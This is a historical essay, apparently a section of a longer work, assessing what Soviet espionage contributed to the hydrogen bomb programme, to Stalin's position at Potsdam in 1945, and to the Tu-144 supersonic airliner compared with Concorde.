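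Beria kept the hydrogen bomb intelligence from most of the scientists working on the weapon. Among the theorists at KB-11, only Zeldovich and one colleague could read the 1945 reports, and only Zeldovich had permission to use the 1948 papers. His assistants in Moscow could not see the 1948 papers, and neither could Tamm's group, which the government had created because of those papers.

The clearest harm was that the group did not know how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, which it needed to know to judge Ginzburg's lithium fuel. Ginzburg and Sakharov assumed that the rate was about the same as for deuterium alone. The stolen papers contained American measurements showing that it was many tens of times higher.

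On 17 March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm and one of Zeldovich's assistants see the data. Officials refused to show the documents to "extra" people but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. The two scientists received the numbers on 27 April, twelve days after the American journal *Physical Review* had published similar measurements.

Ginzburg redid his calculations and reported in August that the fuel was far better than he had thought. The data had been in the Soviet Union for over a year, but the restriction probably delayed his work by only about five months, because he had not suggested lithium until December 1948. Even that delay may not have affected the date of the test, because the government did not order the bomb until February 1950.

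The restriction may have harmed the Soviet program much more than this. In January 1949 Sakharov had suggested using an additional plutonium charge to compress the layer cake before it exploded. He did not know how to make the compression even enough, and the papers he could not read described a possible way. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, argues that Sakharov was better prepared than Teller to see the value of Fuchs's idea. On this view, the refusal of March 1949 was lucky for humanity, because Soviet scientists might otherwise have found the principle before the Americans did.

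Access to Fuchs's papers may have helped, but it was probably not enough on its own. Khariton had read them and knew the layer cake well enough to summarise it for officials in May 1949, yet there is no sign that he connected the two. At the end of March 1950 Beria relented and had the 1948 material sent to the Academy for Tamm to read. Tamm joined Sakharov at KB-11 in April, but the idea went unused for another four years.

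Historians also disagree about what Sakharov knew. Goncharov infers from a June 1949 work plan that Sakharov had already learned how the stolen designs would ignite the Tube. Gorelik believes Sakharov never saw the 1948 papers. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, he quotes Sakharov's memoirs, in which Sakharov wrote that he had only recently begun to suspect that the Tube was based on intelligence and could not prove it. If Sakharov's account is right, one of the project's leading designers worked for years alongside the Tube's developers without knowing that it was an untested foreign idea.

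### The discovery of 1954

After ordinary explosives proved too weak to compress a much larger layer cake, Soviet theorists returned to the idea of using an atomic bomb. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb. They expected hot gases from the first stage to squeeze the second. They noted that much of the energy would begin as radiation but deliberately left this early period out of their calculation. Zeldovich had been able to read Fuchs's description of compression by radiation for almost six years.

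On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Goncharov says that accounts of this explosion convinced scientists at KB-11 that an effective design existed. They reasoned that it could not be a Tube or a layer cake, which left a bomb with two stages. In March and April they realised that radiation could compress the second stage. They tested the new bomb on 22 November 1955, and it released 1.6 megatons even though they had halved its power for safety.

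The dates in the two countries run in a similar order.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Has the idea of a radiation igniter for the Super | Spring 1946 | March 1948, from Fuchs |
| Invents a layered bomb | August 1946 | Autumn 1948 |
| Finds that the Super or Tube will not work | 1950 | December 1953 |
| Makes radiation the basis of a whole bomb | March 1951 | March–April 1954 |
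| Tests such a bomb or device | November 1952 | November 1955 |

Both countries discovered the two-stage design within months of the older design's failure. This suggests that working on the Tube for so long did some harm, and Goncharov calls the decision to end that work the pivotal event that turned the theorists towards two stages. But the American test in March 1954 gave them another strong reason to look, so the Tube was not the only cause of the delay.

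No document records who had the idea in the spring of 1954 or what prompted it. A Soviet designer, Lev Feoktistov, thought that it had come too suddenly to be entirely the Soviets' own and that a few words from a spy might have been enough. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer who also told the doubtful story of the exploding pipeline, argued that a second theft took place in 1954. Goncharov suspected that someone had remembered Fuchs's old report. Gorelik thinks that Sakharov worked out the idea himself and that Zeldovich then recognised it from the report. Holloway told the Bend Bulletin that exactly how the Soviet physicists hit on it "remains unclear" (*Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?*, 2009).

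Evidence for a second theft is weak. Wellerstein and Geist examined more recently released Soviet documents and found nothing to suggest that the designers had inside knowledge of later American bombs. Even after developing their own version, the designers were unsure whether the American one used the same principle. The two historians add that the security services would probably have claimed credit by now, since doing so would have embarrassed Sakharov, who became a famous dissident. Fuchs's report is a more plausible source because Zeldovich certainly had access to it, but the January memo suggests that he was not thinking of it then.

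### Bethe against Teller

American scientists had argued about the value of Fuchs's information before any of this was public. In May 1952 Bethe sent his history to Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that calculations had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong, and that if Soviet scientists had started from Fuchs's information, "it must have led to the same failure". Bethe thought the successful American design had depended on a series of accidents, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet scientists had followed the same course.

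In his August reply, Teller argued that the 1951 invention was a fairly slight modification of ideas already known in 1946, and that a conference in the spring of 1946 had discussed compression by radiation. In a passage quoted by Gorelik, he added that "Dr. Bethe did not attend this conference but Dr. Fuchs did". Teller therefore thought it quite possible that the Soviet Union was well ahead.

Teller and Bethe both had political reasons for their views. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. If Teller was right, that opposition might have lost the United States its lead, whereas Bethe's view meant that Oppenheimer had been wise not to back a design that could not work. Oddly, the argument led Bethe to call Teller's invention a stroke of genius and Teller to insist that it had not been particularly difficult.

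The archives support Bethe on the design, since Soviet scientists pursued the Super, failed as the Americans had, and reached the successful principle three years after them. Teller was better supported on what Fuchs had given away. Holloway notes that Fuchs had passed on the idea of compression by radiation, although he later told the FBI that he had not. Soviet scientists also found the successful principle, which makes it look less accidental than Bethe believed, though by then they knew that the Americans had a working bomb.

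Both men mainly asked whether the stolen ideas could lead to a bomb. In their memos, neither foresaw that a bad design might prompt a government to hire people who would think of a better one. Work on the layer cake then contributed directly to the two-stage bomb. By 1954 the Soviet Union had factories producing the lithium fuel and methods, already tested, for calculating how a layered charge would explode. Wellerstein and Geist also note that the second stage in the January 1954 sketch looks like a layer cake.

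Truman's announcement led to a Soviet decree within four weeks, so the government would probably have brought in a group like Tamm's by February 1950 even without Fuchs's papers. Tamm's group actually began in June 1948, so the papers gave it a head start of roughly twenty months at most. If every later step had been delayed equally, the layer cake test would have taken place in the spring of 1955. The delay would have been shorter if the fuel factories, and not the designers, set the date.

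This estimate covers only the hydrogen bomb papers. Spies had also helped the Soviet Union test its atomic bomb sooner, in August 1949. Truman's announcement was a response to that test, so without any espionage it might also have come later. It is unclear whether the stolen papers sped up or delayed the two-stage bomb. The head start on the layer cake helped, but some of the same theorists were working on the Tube until the end of 1953.

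## Whether Stalin's foreknowledge cancelled the surprise at Potsdam

Besides bomb designs, the atomic spies gave Stalin advance warning that the United States was close to having a new weapon. He had the best chance to use that warning in July 1945, when he met Truman and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, to discuss the future of Europe and the war against Japan. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. Truman told Stalin about the weapon on 24 July, but very vaguely.

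### The conversation of 24 July

At about 7:30 in the evening, as the leaders left the conference table, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter, Charles Bohlen. By his own account, he casually mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". He did not say it was atomic. The *Editor's Note* on the conversation from the US State Department's Office of the Historian draws on memoirs because the editors found no official record. Others at Potsdam later added their own versions.

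| Person | Published | Stalin's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| James Byrnes, US Secretary of State | 1947 | Was glad to hear of the bomb and hoped the Americans would use it |
| William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff | 1950 | Showed no special interest |
| Winston Churchill | 1953 | Seemed delighted but asked no questions |
| Harry Truman | 1955 | Was glad and hoped for "good use" of it against Japan |
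| Anthony Eden, British foreign secretary | 1965 | Said only "thank you" |
| Vyacheslav Molotov, Soviet foreign minister | 1991 | Reacted very calmly |

The six accounts are not all independent. Byrnes and Leahy were repeating what Truman had told them, and Churchill watched from about five yards away. Molotov described himself as part of the conversation, but the historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* that nobody else noticed him there. Apart from Stalin, only Truman and the Soviet interpreter, Vladimir Pavlov, certainly heard every word, and they disagreed about how Stalin responded, with Pavlov saying that he only nodded.

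The accounts also differ on whether Truman said he planned to use the weapon. Byrnes wrote that Truman told Stalin the United States would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Truman's memoirs mention no such warning. If Byrnes was right, Truman himself told Stalin of the plan thirteen days before Hiroshima.

The Americans and British mostly took Stalin's calm for ignorance. On the back of a conference photograph (Truman Library, 1945), Truman wrote that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!" Byrnes expected questions the next day. When none came, he decided that the Russians thought it improper to ask, since they kept their own weapons secret. In 1958 he acknowledged the theory that spies had forewarned Stalin, but still believed that Stalin had missed the importance of the news. In 1959 Truman told an interviewer that Stalin had known no more about the bomb than "the man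 in the moon", although a British court had convicted Klaus Fuchs of spying in 1950.

Soviet memoirs describe a different reaction in private. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, wrote that Stalin had deliberately hidden his feelings. According to The New York Times' *Zhukov, in Book Sold to British, Depicts Stalin at Potsdam Talks* (1969), Stalin afterwards drew Zhukov and Molotov aside. "They simply want to raise the price," he told them, and said that Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, would have to hurry. Molotov recalled that "we got the point at once". Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered Stalin swearing and predicting that the Americans would use their monopoly to impose their plans for Europe.

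These men were writing or talking decades later, and they had an obvious interest in showing that Truman had not fooled Stalin. A remark from the time gives their accounts some support. On 7 August 1945, the day after Hiroshima, Molotov told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, "You Americans can keep a secret when you want to." Harriman noticed "something like a smirk" and concluded that the bomb had been no secret.

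### What the spies had reported

Soviet intelligence knew roughly when the test would take place. *Racing the Enemy* (Hasegawa, 2005), a history of the end of the Pacific war, reports that on 2 June Fuchs told his courier about the approaching test. In mid-June a Soviet intelligence officer told Moscow that the test was expected on 10 July.

Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, passed this date to Beria in a letter itself dated 10 July. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) is an English translation with notes by the letter's Russian editors. Merkulov cited several reliable agents and predicted an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The editors put the actual figure at 15,000 to 20,000 tons, so the bomb was three or four times as powerful as Beria had reason to expect.

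Whether Stalin saw the letter is less certain. Hasegawa writes that news of the test went to Stalin immediately. The Russian editors say only that Beria may well have given Stalin the letter before Stalin left for Potsdam on 16 July. They base this on the fact that the original is missing from Beria's papers, but nobody had searched Stalin's papers for it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway was similarly cautious about the letter but had no doubt that Stalin understood what Truman meant. Stalin had already signed orders expanding the Soviet project, and he had a very good memory.

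Stalin may not have known that the test had succeeded. Hasegawa describes Stalin telephoning Beria after the session to ask about it. Beria said the test should have taken place two weeks earlier, but he had received no reports of a large explosion. Stalin replied that it had taken place a week earlier and that disinformation had misled Beria. The story fits the letter's mistaken date but doesn't explain how Stalin knew the right one, so it is weak evidence for what he knew before Truman spoke.

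Holloway found no good evidence of when Stalin learned that the atomic test had succeeded, and no document showing that spies had told him of the plan to bomb Japan. If they had reported neither, Truman's vague remark was valuable confirmation that the weapon they had described now existed.

### How much bargaining power there was to lose

American leaders had hoped that the bomb would help them in negotiations. According to the National Security Archive, Truman and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, discussed what Moscow should concede in return for a nuclear partnership, including settlements over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. According to another note by the State Department's Office of the Historian, after a full report on the test arrived at Potsdam, Stimson found Churchill "rather inclined to use it as an argument in our favor".

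On one reading of the conversation, the spies had already removed Truman's advantage of surprise. Stalin had known about the American project for years, so Truman could not shock him into a concession. Stalin could hide his reaction, recognise the remark as pressure and prepare to resist it.

But Truman did not ask for anything in return. Holloway, in the account published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, found that Western officials discussed the bomb as a "master card" over Eastern Europe but never worked out how to use it. Stalin's calm does not prove that foreknowledge helped him either. A man who knew nothing might have reacted the same way to so vague a remark, which is how most of the Western witnesses explained his calm.

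In 1958 Byrnes gave the historian Herbert Feis another reason for the vagueness. He said he had wanted Stalin to know as little as possible, because a full account might bring the Soviet Union into the war with Japan sooner. Byrnes was speaking thirteen years after the event, but the diary of his aide Walter Brown supports him. On 24 July Brown wrote that Byrnes hoped Japan would surrender after the atomic bomb, before the Soviet Union could get in "so much on the kill". If this was the main purpose, the Americans were trying to avoid alarming Stalin.

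Any bargaining advantage from surprise would also have been brief. The conference ended nine days after the conversation, and four days after that the world knew about the bomb. From then on, stolen information about the number of American bombs was probably more useful to Soviet negotiators. Holloway credits Fuchs with letting them know that the United States had only a handful (nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947), far too few to threaten the Soviet Union seriously. Stalin expected atomic threats and took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe. He might have done so even without the figures, because he thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

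### The race to enter the war with Japan

Stalin stood to lose promised gains in East Asia if he misjudged the bomb. Roosevelt had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights over ports and railways in Manchuria if the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan. Hasegawa (2023) explains in *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* that Stalin did not expect to get these by diplomacy and thought he had to conquer the territory. If an American bomb made Japan surrender first, he might get nothing.

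If Stalin had understood this danger in July, he should have tried to attack Japan as early as possible. On 17 July he told Truman that the Soviet Union would enter the war on 15 August, according to Truman's diary, published in American Heritage. On 24 July, a few hours before the conversation, the Soviet chief of staff, Aleksei Antonov, told his American and British counterparts that Soviet forces would be ready in the second half of August. Antonov later learned from Stalin that the Americans had a new bomb, but in his memoir the head of Antonov's operations division reports no change in the plans for Japan.

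Stalin did bring forward his attack on Japan after Hiroshima. Holloway says that he had set it for 10 August and moved it up by 48 hours because he feared the war would end without him. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August. American Heritage compared that date with the 15 August date in Truman's diary and inferred that Hiroshima had made Stalin hurry. Holloway's date suggests that Stalin brought the attack forward by only two days, and that the other five were the difference between the date he gave Truman and the one he planned. The final date also happened to be exactly three months after Germany's defeat, as Stalin had promised at earlier conferences.

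This timing supports, but does not prove, the view that Stalin did not grasp what the bomb would mean until the Americans used it. He was moving half a million troops from Europe to the Far East, and they may not have been ready to attack much sooner, however worried he was in July.

Hasegawa thinks Stalin did begin to worry on 24 July. The next day Japan's ambassador in Moscow again asked the Soviet Union to help negotiate an end to the war. A Soviet deputy foreign minister suggested stalling the Japanese by asking for further details, but Molotov wrote "Not necessary" beside the suggestion. Hasegawa takes this to mean that Soviet leaders had stopped trying to deceive Japan and were concentrating on the attack. But Molotov may have thought silence would stall the Japanese just as well.

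Whatever Stalin suspected, he did not know the American timetable. On 25 July an American general ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued a demand for Japan's surrender. Stalin had expected to sign it and had hoped that an Allied invitation would justify breaking his neutrality pact with Japan, but Truman left him out. Years of espionage had revealed the weapon, but the decisions about when to use it and whether to involve the Soviet Union were only days or weeks old, so the United States could still surprise him by using it.

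### The decree of 20 August

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet project was growing only modestly. In May 1945, with the war in Europe over, Beria and Kurchatov asked for just 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff, although a bomb would need an entire industry.

On 20 August Stalin signed a decree creating that industry. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) gives the full text. Beria's Special Committee had nine members, including Kurchatov, and took charge of everything from geological surveys to building the bomb. It was also to exploit uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. A new directorate under the committee ran the laboratories and factories, and the committee set its funding and workforce. Other Soviet organisations could not interfere in this work or ask about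 it without special permission.

The decree came 27 days after Truman spoke to Stalin and two weeks after Hiroshima. Gordin suggests that Truman's remark accelerated the Soviet project, and the Soviet memoirs support him. Stalin could have decided at Potsdam and then needed the following weeks to return home, fight Japan and have officials draft the decree. Holloway calls the remark a political shock but considers Hiroshima the background to the decree. The modest plans of May fit both explanations, but they count against the idea that Stalin had already grasped the bomb's importance from his spies.

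Hiroshima gave Stalin several reasons to act that the spies' reports had not. The bomb was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected, and the Americans had shown that they would use it on a city. The bombing also removed the suspicion that the reports were a trap. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent quotes Beria's threat to an intelligence adviser: "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." According to Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence*, Stalin also kept his distance from the reports on the bomb, as he had from intelligence before the German invasion of 1941. His caution nearly led to disaster in 1941 but was more reasonable for an untested bomb.

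Knowing that a weapon exists, believing that it will work and acting on that belief are therefore separate steps, and theft reliably helps only with the first. Stalin had known of Western work on a bomb since 1942. He may have become convinced that the bomb worked when Truman spoke to him, and Hiroshima removed any doubt. He then acted by issuing the decree.

Stalin also wanted more stolen information once he was convinced. The decree's last point instructed Beria to obtain "more complete technical and economic information about the uranium industry and about atomic bombs". It also put him in charge of all the intelligence agencies' work on the subject, so he now controlled both the spies and the factories that would use what they stole.

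## Whether the Tu-144 was a copy of Concorde

The Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner, is a less certain case of copying than the first Soviet atomic bomb, whose designers eventually admitted that it was a copy. The Tu-144 looked so much like Concorde that British newspapers called it "Concordski". Spies stole Concorde documents, and the Tu-144 flew before Concorde. But both aircraft flew in public for years, so engineers could compare them, and they found large differences.

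The two programmes began at almost the same time. A Soviet magazine published the concept of the Tu-144 in January 1962, Britain and France agreed later that year to build Concorde together, and the Soviet government approved its own project in July 1963. According to The New World's *The rise and fall of Concordski*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a rival when he learned of the plans for Concorde, and he wanted it to fly sooner and faster than Concorde. The job went to the Tupolev design bureau, which also built bombers.

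### The spies and the evidence about them

Sergei Pavlov ran the Paris office of Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline. He recruited French Communists and paid informants to get documents from the French factory in Toulouse that was building Concorde. British and American intelligence warned the French security service, the DST. On 1 February 1965 Pavlov went to a restaurant to meet a contact and sat for two hours opposite a DST officer without realising it. The DST arrested him as he tried to leave and found drawings of Concorde's landing gear and anti-lock brakes among his belongings. France expelled him, and he became deputy minister for civil aviation in Moscow.

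Other spies continued to smuggle out Concorde's plans. *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde*, a popular history, cites a declassified CIA report about two Czechoslovak priests who helped smuggle microfilm of them. Spies posing as tourists carried the microfilm in toothpaste tubes on the Ostend–Warsaw Express. The two priests were apparently Jean Sarrady and Stephan Krigovsky, whom the French caught dressed as priests. In April 1967 a French court sentenced them to four and eight years in prison.

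Sergei Fabiew had worked with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, since 1962 when the French arrested him in March 1977, as he was about to board a plane at Orly airport. They had decoded messages in which Moscow congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde. A court sentenced him to twenty years in prison in February 1978. His conviction is good evidence that he was a spy, but weaker evidence of what he delivered. The claim that he obtained the complete plans comes from an intelligence service praising its own agent. The public accounts also do not date the delivery, so the plans may have arrived too late to affect the Tu-144's design.

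The largest haul came from Britain. In 1967, the KGB recruited an engineer, code-named Ace, who allegedly handed over some 90,000 pages. The pages covered Concorde and two slower airliners, the British Super VC-10 and the American Lockheed L-1011, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *How the Concorde Plans Were Secretly Given To the Russians*. Farber (2023) reported in *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde* that they also included designs for Concorde's Olympus 593 engines.

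The evidence about Ace comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly made notes on its files and later defected to Britain. The notes are one man's record of what KGB officers had written about their own agent, and no court tested them. When the files first became public, The Independent reported that Ace had supplied 900,000 pages, which is probably a mistake, since later accounts give 90,000.

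Accounts also differ on where Ace worked. Some say he worked for the British Aircraft Corporation, which was building the British half of Concorde at Filton, near Bristol. Calder Walton, the Harvard historian who studied Mitrokhin's notes for a 2023 documentary, identified him as Ivor Gregory, an engineer at British European Airways. An airline engineer seems the better fit, because he could plausibly have seen papers on aircraft from several manufacturers, including an American one.

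John Britton, an engineer at Filton, told the Telegraph that something had seemed wrong there in 1965. Ace cannot explain that suspicion if he worked for an airline, and in any case the KGB did not recruit him until two years later. Another possible source is an electronics engineer who worked for the British Aircraft Corporation from November 1967 to February 1970. According to newspaper reports, he claimed in 1971 to have passed secrets to the Soviet trade delegation for £5,000, after monthly meetings at a London Underground station.

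The Soviets also tried to get information openly. In the mid-1960s their embassy in London invited British engine builders for friendly talks, and all the guests were from the Olympus 593 team. An MP who had been a Rolls-Royce manager raised the matter with the aviation minister in November 1966.

### What physics explains

Jock Lowe, who flew Concorde for 26 years, told The New World that only a delta wing, the triangular shape both aircraft used, would work for a supersonic airliner. "There's no need to copy," he said. The wing has to be slender enough to cause little drag at twice the speed of sound but large enough to hold the aircraft up when it lands.

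Several other similarities follow from that choice. A delta-winged aircraft does not need a separate horizontal tail, because flaps called elevons on the back of the wing can control both pitch and roll. It also lands with its nose high, so the pilots cannot see the runway unless the nose droops. The two aircraft had similar cruising speeds because both were made mainly of aluminium alloy, which weakens as air friction heats it. This limited them to a little over twice the speed of sound.

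The Tupolev bureau had also studied two supersonic bombers, the Tu-125 and the Tu-135. It built neither, but the work taught its engineers about heating and engine intakes at supersonic speeds. Early versions of the Tu-144 derived from the Tu-135.

The details that physics leaves open are better evidence of copying, and most of them differ.

| Part | Concorde | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Curved delta with a subtle twist | Similar outline on the prototype but without the same twist; a new double delta on later aircraft |
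| Engine position | In pairs, well out under each wing | Close together on the prototype, further apart on later aircraft |
| Engine intakes | Short | About twice as long |
| Small forward wings | None | Retractable pair behind the cockpit on later aircraft |
| Cruising power | No afterburners | Afterburners on all but the last version |
| Stopping | Wheel brakes and reverse thrust | Wheel brakes and parachutes |
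| Cabin cooling | Fuel absorbs the heat | Cooling turbines |

The Tu-144's engine intakes are perhaps the best evidence that its designers worked independently. An intake has to slow supersonic air before it reaches the engine, and the flow must be smooth or the engine may surge. Jean Rech, an engineer at Concorde's French manufacturer, Sud Aviation, thought the Soviet designers had made their intakes so long because they wrongly believed the length was needed to smooth the flow. The Tupolev bureau later planned a version with intakes ten feet shorter. Engineers who had obtained and understood Concorde's intake drawings would have had little reason to make this mistake.

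The Tu-144's small forward wings, called canards, were its own solution to a problem with delta wings, and Concorde had nothing like them. Lowering a delta wing's elevons to gain lift also pushes the nose down. The canards lifted the nose again, so the Tu-144 could land more slowly.

The engine position is the strongest sign of borrowing in the table. When the Tu-144 appeared at the Paris air show in 1971, its engines sat close together under the fuselage. By the 1973 show the bureau had moved them outwards, as on Concorde. The bureau might have got the idea from stolen papers, but Concorde had been flying since 1969 and anyone could see where its engines were. The wing changed in the same period, and that change is known to have come from the bureau's own tests of wing designs on a modified MiG-21 fighter. The test results came too late for the prototype but led to a new wing for the later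 aircraft.

The braking system is one of the few parts for which the stolen drawings are known. Pavlov had plans of Concorde's landing gear and anti-lock brakes in early 1965, yet the Tu-144 had a different undercarriage and needed parachutes to stop. The bureau may still have learned something from the drawings, since designers can borrow a brake's principle without copying its appearance. Lowe said of the aircraft as a whole that if the Soviets did copy Concorde, they didn't do a very good job.

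### The parts that were hardest to make

The Tu-144's worst problem was its engine. Soviet studies had shown that a supersonic airliner's engines had to burn no more than 1.2 kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust while cruising. The only suitable engine available in time, the NK-144, burned 1.58, nearly a third more. It also needed its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, throughout supersonic flight. The aircraft could fly only about 2,500 kilometres with this engine.

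Work on a better engine, the RD-36-51, began in 1964, but engineers took many years to make it efficient and reliable. It eventually gave the last version of the Tu-144 a range of 5,330 kilometres with a full load, compared with Concorde's 6,470. The RD-36-51 was not a copy of Concorde's Olympus engine. Its exhaust nozzle, for example, used a movable plug, which Concorde's designers had studied and rejected because they were unsure they could keep it cool with an afterburner running.

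There is no sign that anyone tried to build an Olympus engine from Ace's papers, and by the time they arrived the Soviet engine was years into development. The papers are therefore weak evidence that stolen drawings don't give a thief the ability to build. The Soviets also kept looking for Western equipment as well as documents. Tupolev wanted to buy Concorde's electronic engine controls from the British firm Lucas, but could not get permission because the controls also had military uses. In 1977 a British member of Parliament was still complaining about British firms making equipment for the NK-144.

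The airframe was also vulnerable to cracking. The factory machined many parts from aluminium slabs more than 19 metres long, which reduced the number of joints but left nothing to stop a crack once it started. Some slabs contained defects that inspectors had missed. In a 1976 ground test, an airframe cracked at 70 percent of the load it was supposed to withstand in flight, and the cracks ran for many metres.

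Alexander Poukhov, who worked on the Tu-144 and later became one of the bureau's senior designers, estimated in 1998 that the project had been 10 to 15 years beyond what Soviet industry could do. As a designer, he had some motive to blame industry rather than the design, but his estimate fits the problems with the engine and airframe, which were in metallurgy, manufacturing and inspection. Drawings of Concorde would have helped only partly with those.

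### From first flight to last passenger

The Soviet Union won the races that it could win with a prototype.

| Milestone | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 31 December 1968 | 2 March 1969 |
| First supersonic flight | 5 June 1969 | 1 October 1969 |
| Twice the speed of sound | 26 May 1970 | 4 November 1970 |
| First commercial flight | 26 December 1975, with mail | January 1976 |
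| First airline passengers | 1 November 1977 | January 1976 |
| Last airline passengers | 1 June 1978 | 2003 |

The Tu-144 carried only mail and freight between Moscow and Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, for nearly two years. RFE/RL's *Soviet Icarus* says officials chose the route because few people lived beneath it. The plane then carried passengers once a week for seven months. The trip took two hours, less than half the time of an ordinary jet, but the engines and air conditioning were so loud that passengers passed each other notes.

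The Tu-144 made 102 commercial flights, of which 55 carried passengers. The New World gives an average of 58 passengers on those flights, a number kept low partly because Aeroflot wanted to limit the deaths in a crash. That makes about 3,200 people in all, enough to fill 25 Concordes. In 181 hours over all 102 flights, the aircraft suffered at least 226 failures, more than one an hour. One of its pilots, Aleksandr Larin, recalled a flight in January 1978 on which more than twenty systems failed. An alarm siren sounded for 75 minutes until the crew stuffed a passenger's pillow into the horn.

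On 23 May 1978 a new version of the Tu-144 caught fire during a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. Aeroflot stopped carrying passengers on the Tu-144 nine days later, and the government cancelled the programme in 1983, after the factory had completed sixteen aircraft. In the 1990s NASA paid to convert one of them into a flying laboratory for research on future supersonic airliners. It made 27 flights with new engines taken from a bomber design.

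Concorde carried passengers for 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000, which killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. It was a much better aircraft than the Tu-144, but it was not a commercial success either. Only Air France and British Airways bought it, and both belonged to the governments that had paid for its development. It burned 25,600 litres of fuel an hour and carried at most 128 passengers, according to DW's *Remembering Concorde, 50 years on*.

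### The crash at the 1973 Paris air show

On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 took off for its display just after Concorde's. It climbed steeply to about 4,000 feet, levelled off and then dived. As the pilots tried to pull out, the left wing broke away and the aircraft fell in pieces on the town of Goussainville, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground.

The French and Soviet investigators found no abnormality in the design. They thought human error most likely but declared the cause of the crash unidentified, FlightGlobal reports. They suggested that a French Mirage reconnaissance jet had surprised the crew and that a dropped television camera had then jammed the controls, but had no material evidence for either. In a documentary transcript that Bell (1999) reposted, the French investigator Jean Forestier admitted that nobody had warned the Soviet crew about the Mirage, though Concorde's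 crew had been told. Howard Moon, who wrote a history of the Tu-144, suspected that the two governments had made a deal. Both stood to gain from clearing the aircraft, since the French wanted permission to fly Concorde over the Soviet Union.

FlightGlobal finds a later account by senior members of the Tu-144 programme more convincing. The aircraft carried an experimental stabilising system that the crew was not supposed to use, but investigators found its panel open and two switches on. One of them controlled an unfinished part of the system, which stayed inactive while the canards were out. When the crew retracted the canards, the system suddenly pushed the elevons down by 10 degrees and the aircraft dived. The pilots pulled back hard, with little effect, then extended the canards again. This switched the system off, and the elevons swung up so abruptly that they overloaded the wing.

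Flight data support this account, but the chief designer, Aleksei Tupolev, helped write it, and he had an interest in blaming a switch rather than a weak wing. Vadim Razumikhin, another designer, wrote that the aircraft broke up under a load below its design limit, and the metallurgist Iosif Fridlyander blamed defects in the alloy. Both explanations could be partly right. After the crash, the bureau changed the stabilising system and strengthened the airframe.

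Neither explanation involves a part taken from Concorde. In 1981 a former spy suggested on British television that false information about Concorde might have contributed to the crash, but the canards and the stabilising system were Soviet additions, and the factory's method of making the wing was also Soviet.

### What the theft bought

*The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde* credits the spy ring with letting the Soviet Union catch up and fly three months before Concorde. The lead was actually 61 days, which makes the claim easier to believe in one respect, because the spies needed to save the bureau only nine weeks of work to change which aircraft flew first.

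Much of the stolen material, however, came too late to shape the prototype. The bureau originally planned to have the first aircraft ready in 1966, so it must have settled the prototype's main features by the middle of the decade. Pavlov's drawings and the priests' microfilm could have arrived in time, along with anything Fabiew had sent by then. Ace began only in 1967, and Farber dates his deliveries to the 1970s, after the prototype had flown. The most famous of the Concorde spies therefore probably contributed little or nothing to the first flight.

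Concorde's delays contributed more than espionage to the Tu-144 flying first. Concorde's makers had planned a first flight for February 1968 but postponed it several times to fix problems and test components more thoroughly. If they had kept to that date, Concorde would have flown ten months before the Tu-144. The Soviet government had ordered in 1963 that its aircraft should fly in 1968, and the Tupolev bureau met the deadline on the last day of the year, with staff often working 48-hour shifts. The bureau might have missed it without stolen information, but nobody has identified a part of the prototype that was finished sooner because of that information.

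The deadline also affected what the bureau built. The prototype was a demonstrator, and engineers were already developing a very different aircraft for production, with another wing, undercarriage and engine layout, so winning the race to fly first did not bring an airliner into service early. The Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde but carried its first passengers 21 months after Concorde did. It took almost nine years to go from first flight to passenger service, while Concorde took less than seven. Brian Calvert, Concorde's technical flight manager, thought the rush to fly had badly harmed the Soviet programme.

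The effects of haste and missing know-how on the Tu-144 are hard to separate, because each made the other worse. More time would have let engineers test the airframe before passengers flew in it, and better inspection of the aluminium would have left fewer defects for those tests to find. The engine's problems were due more to missing know-how than to haste, since the RD-36-51 had been in development for over a decade and was still not ready when passenger flights began. The bureau was also working on bombers and other airliners, which Moon thought distracted it from the Tu-144.

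The Tu-144 would have lacked a market even with better stolen plans. By the late 1970s Soviet aviation was short of fuel, and officials were promoting the Il-86, a large subsonic airliner that could carry far more people at a much lower cost per seat. Khrushchev had followed Britain and France in pursuing a supersonic airliner, which proved uneconomic for them too. He did not need spies to do that, because their project was public knowledge.

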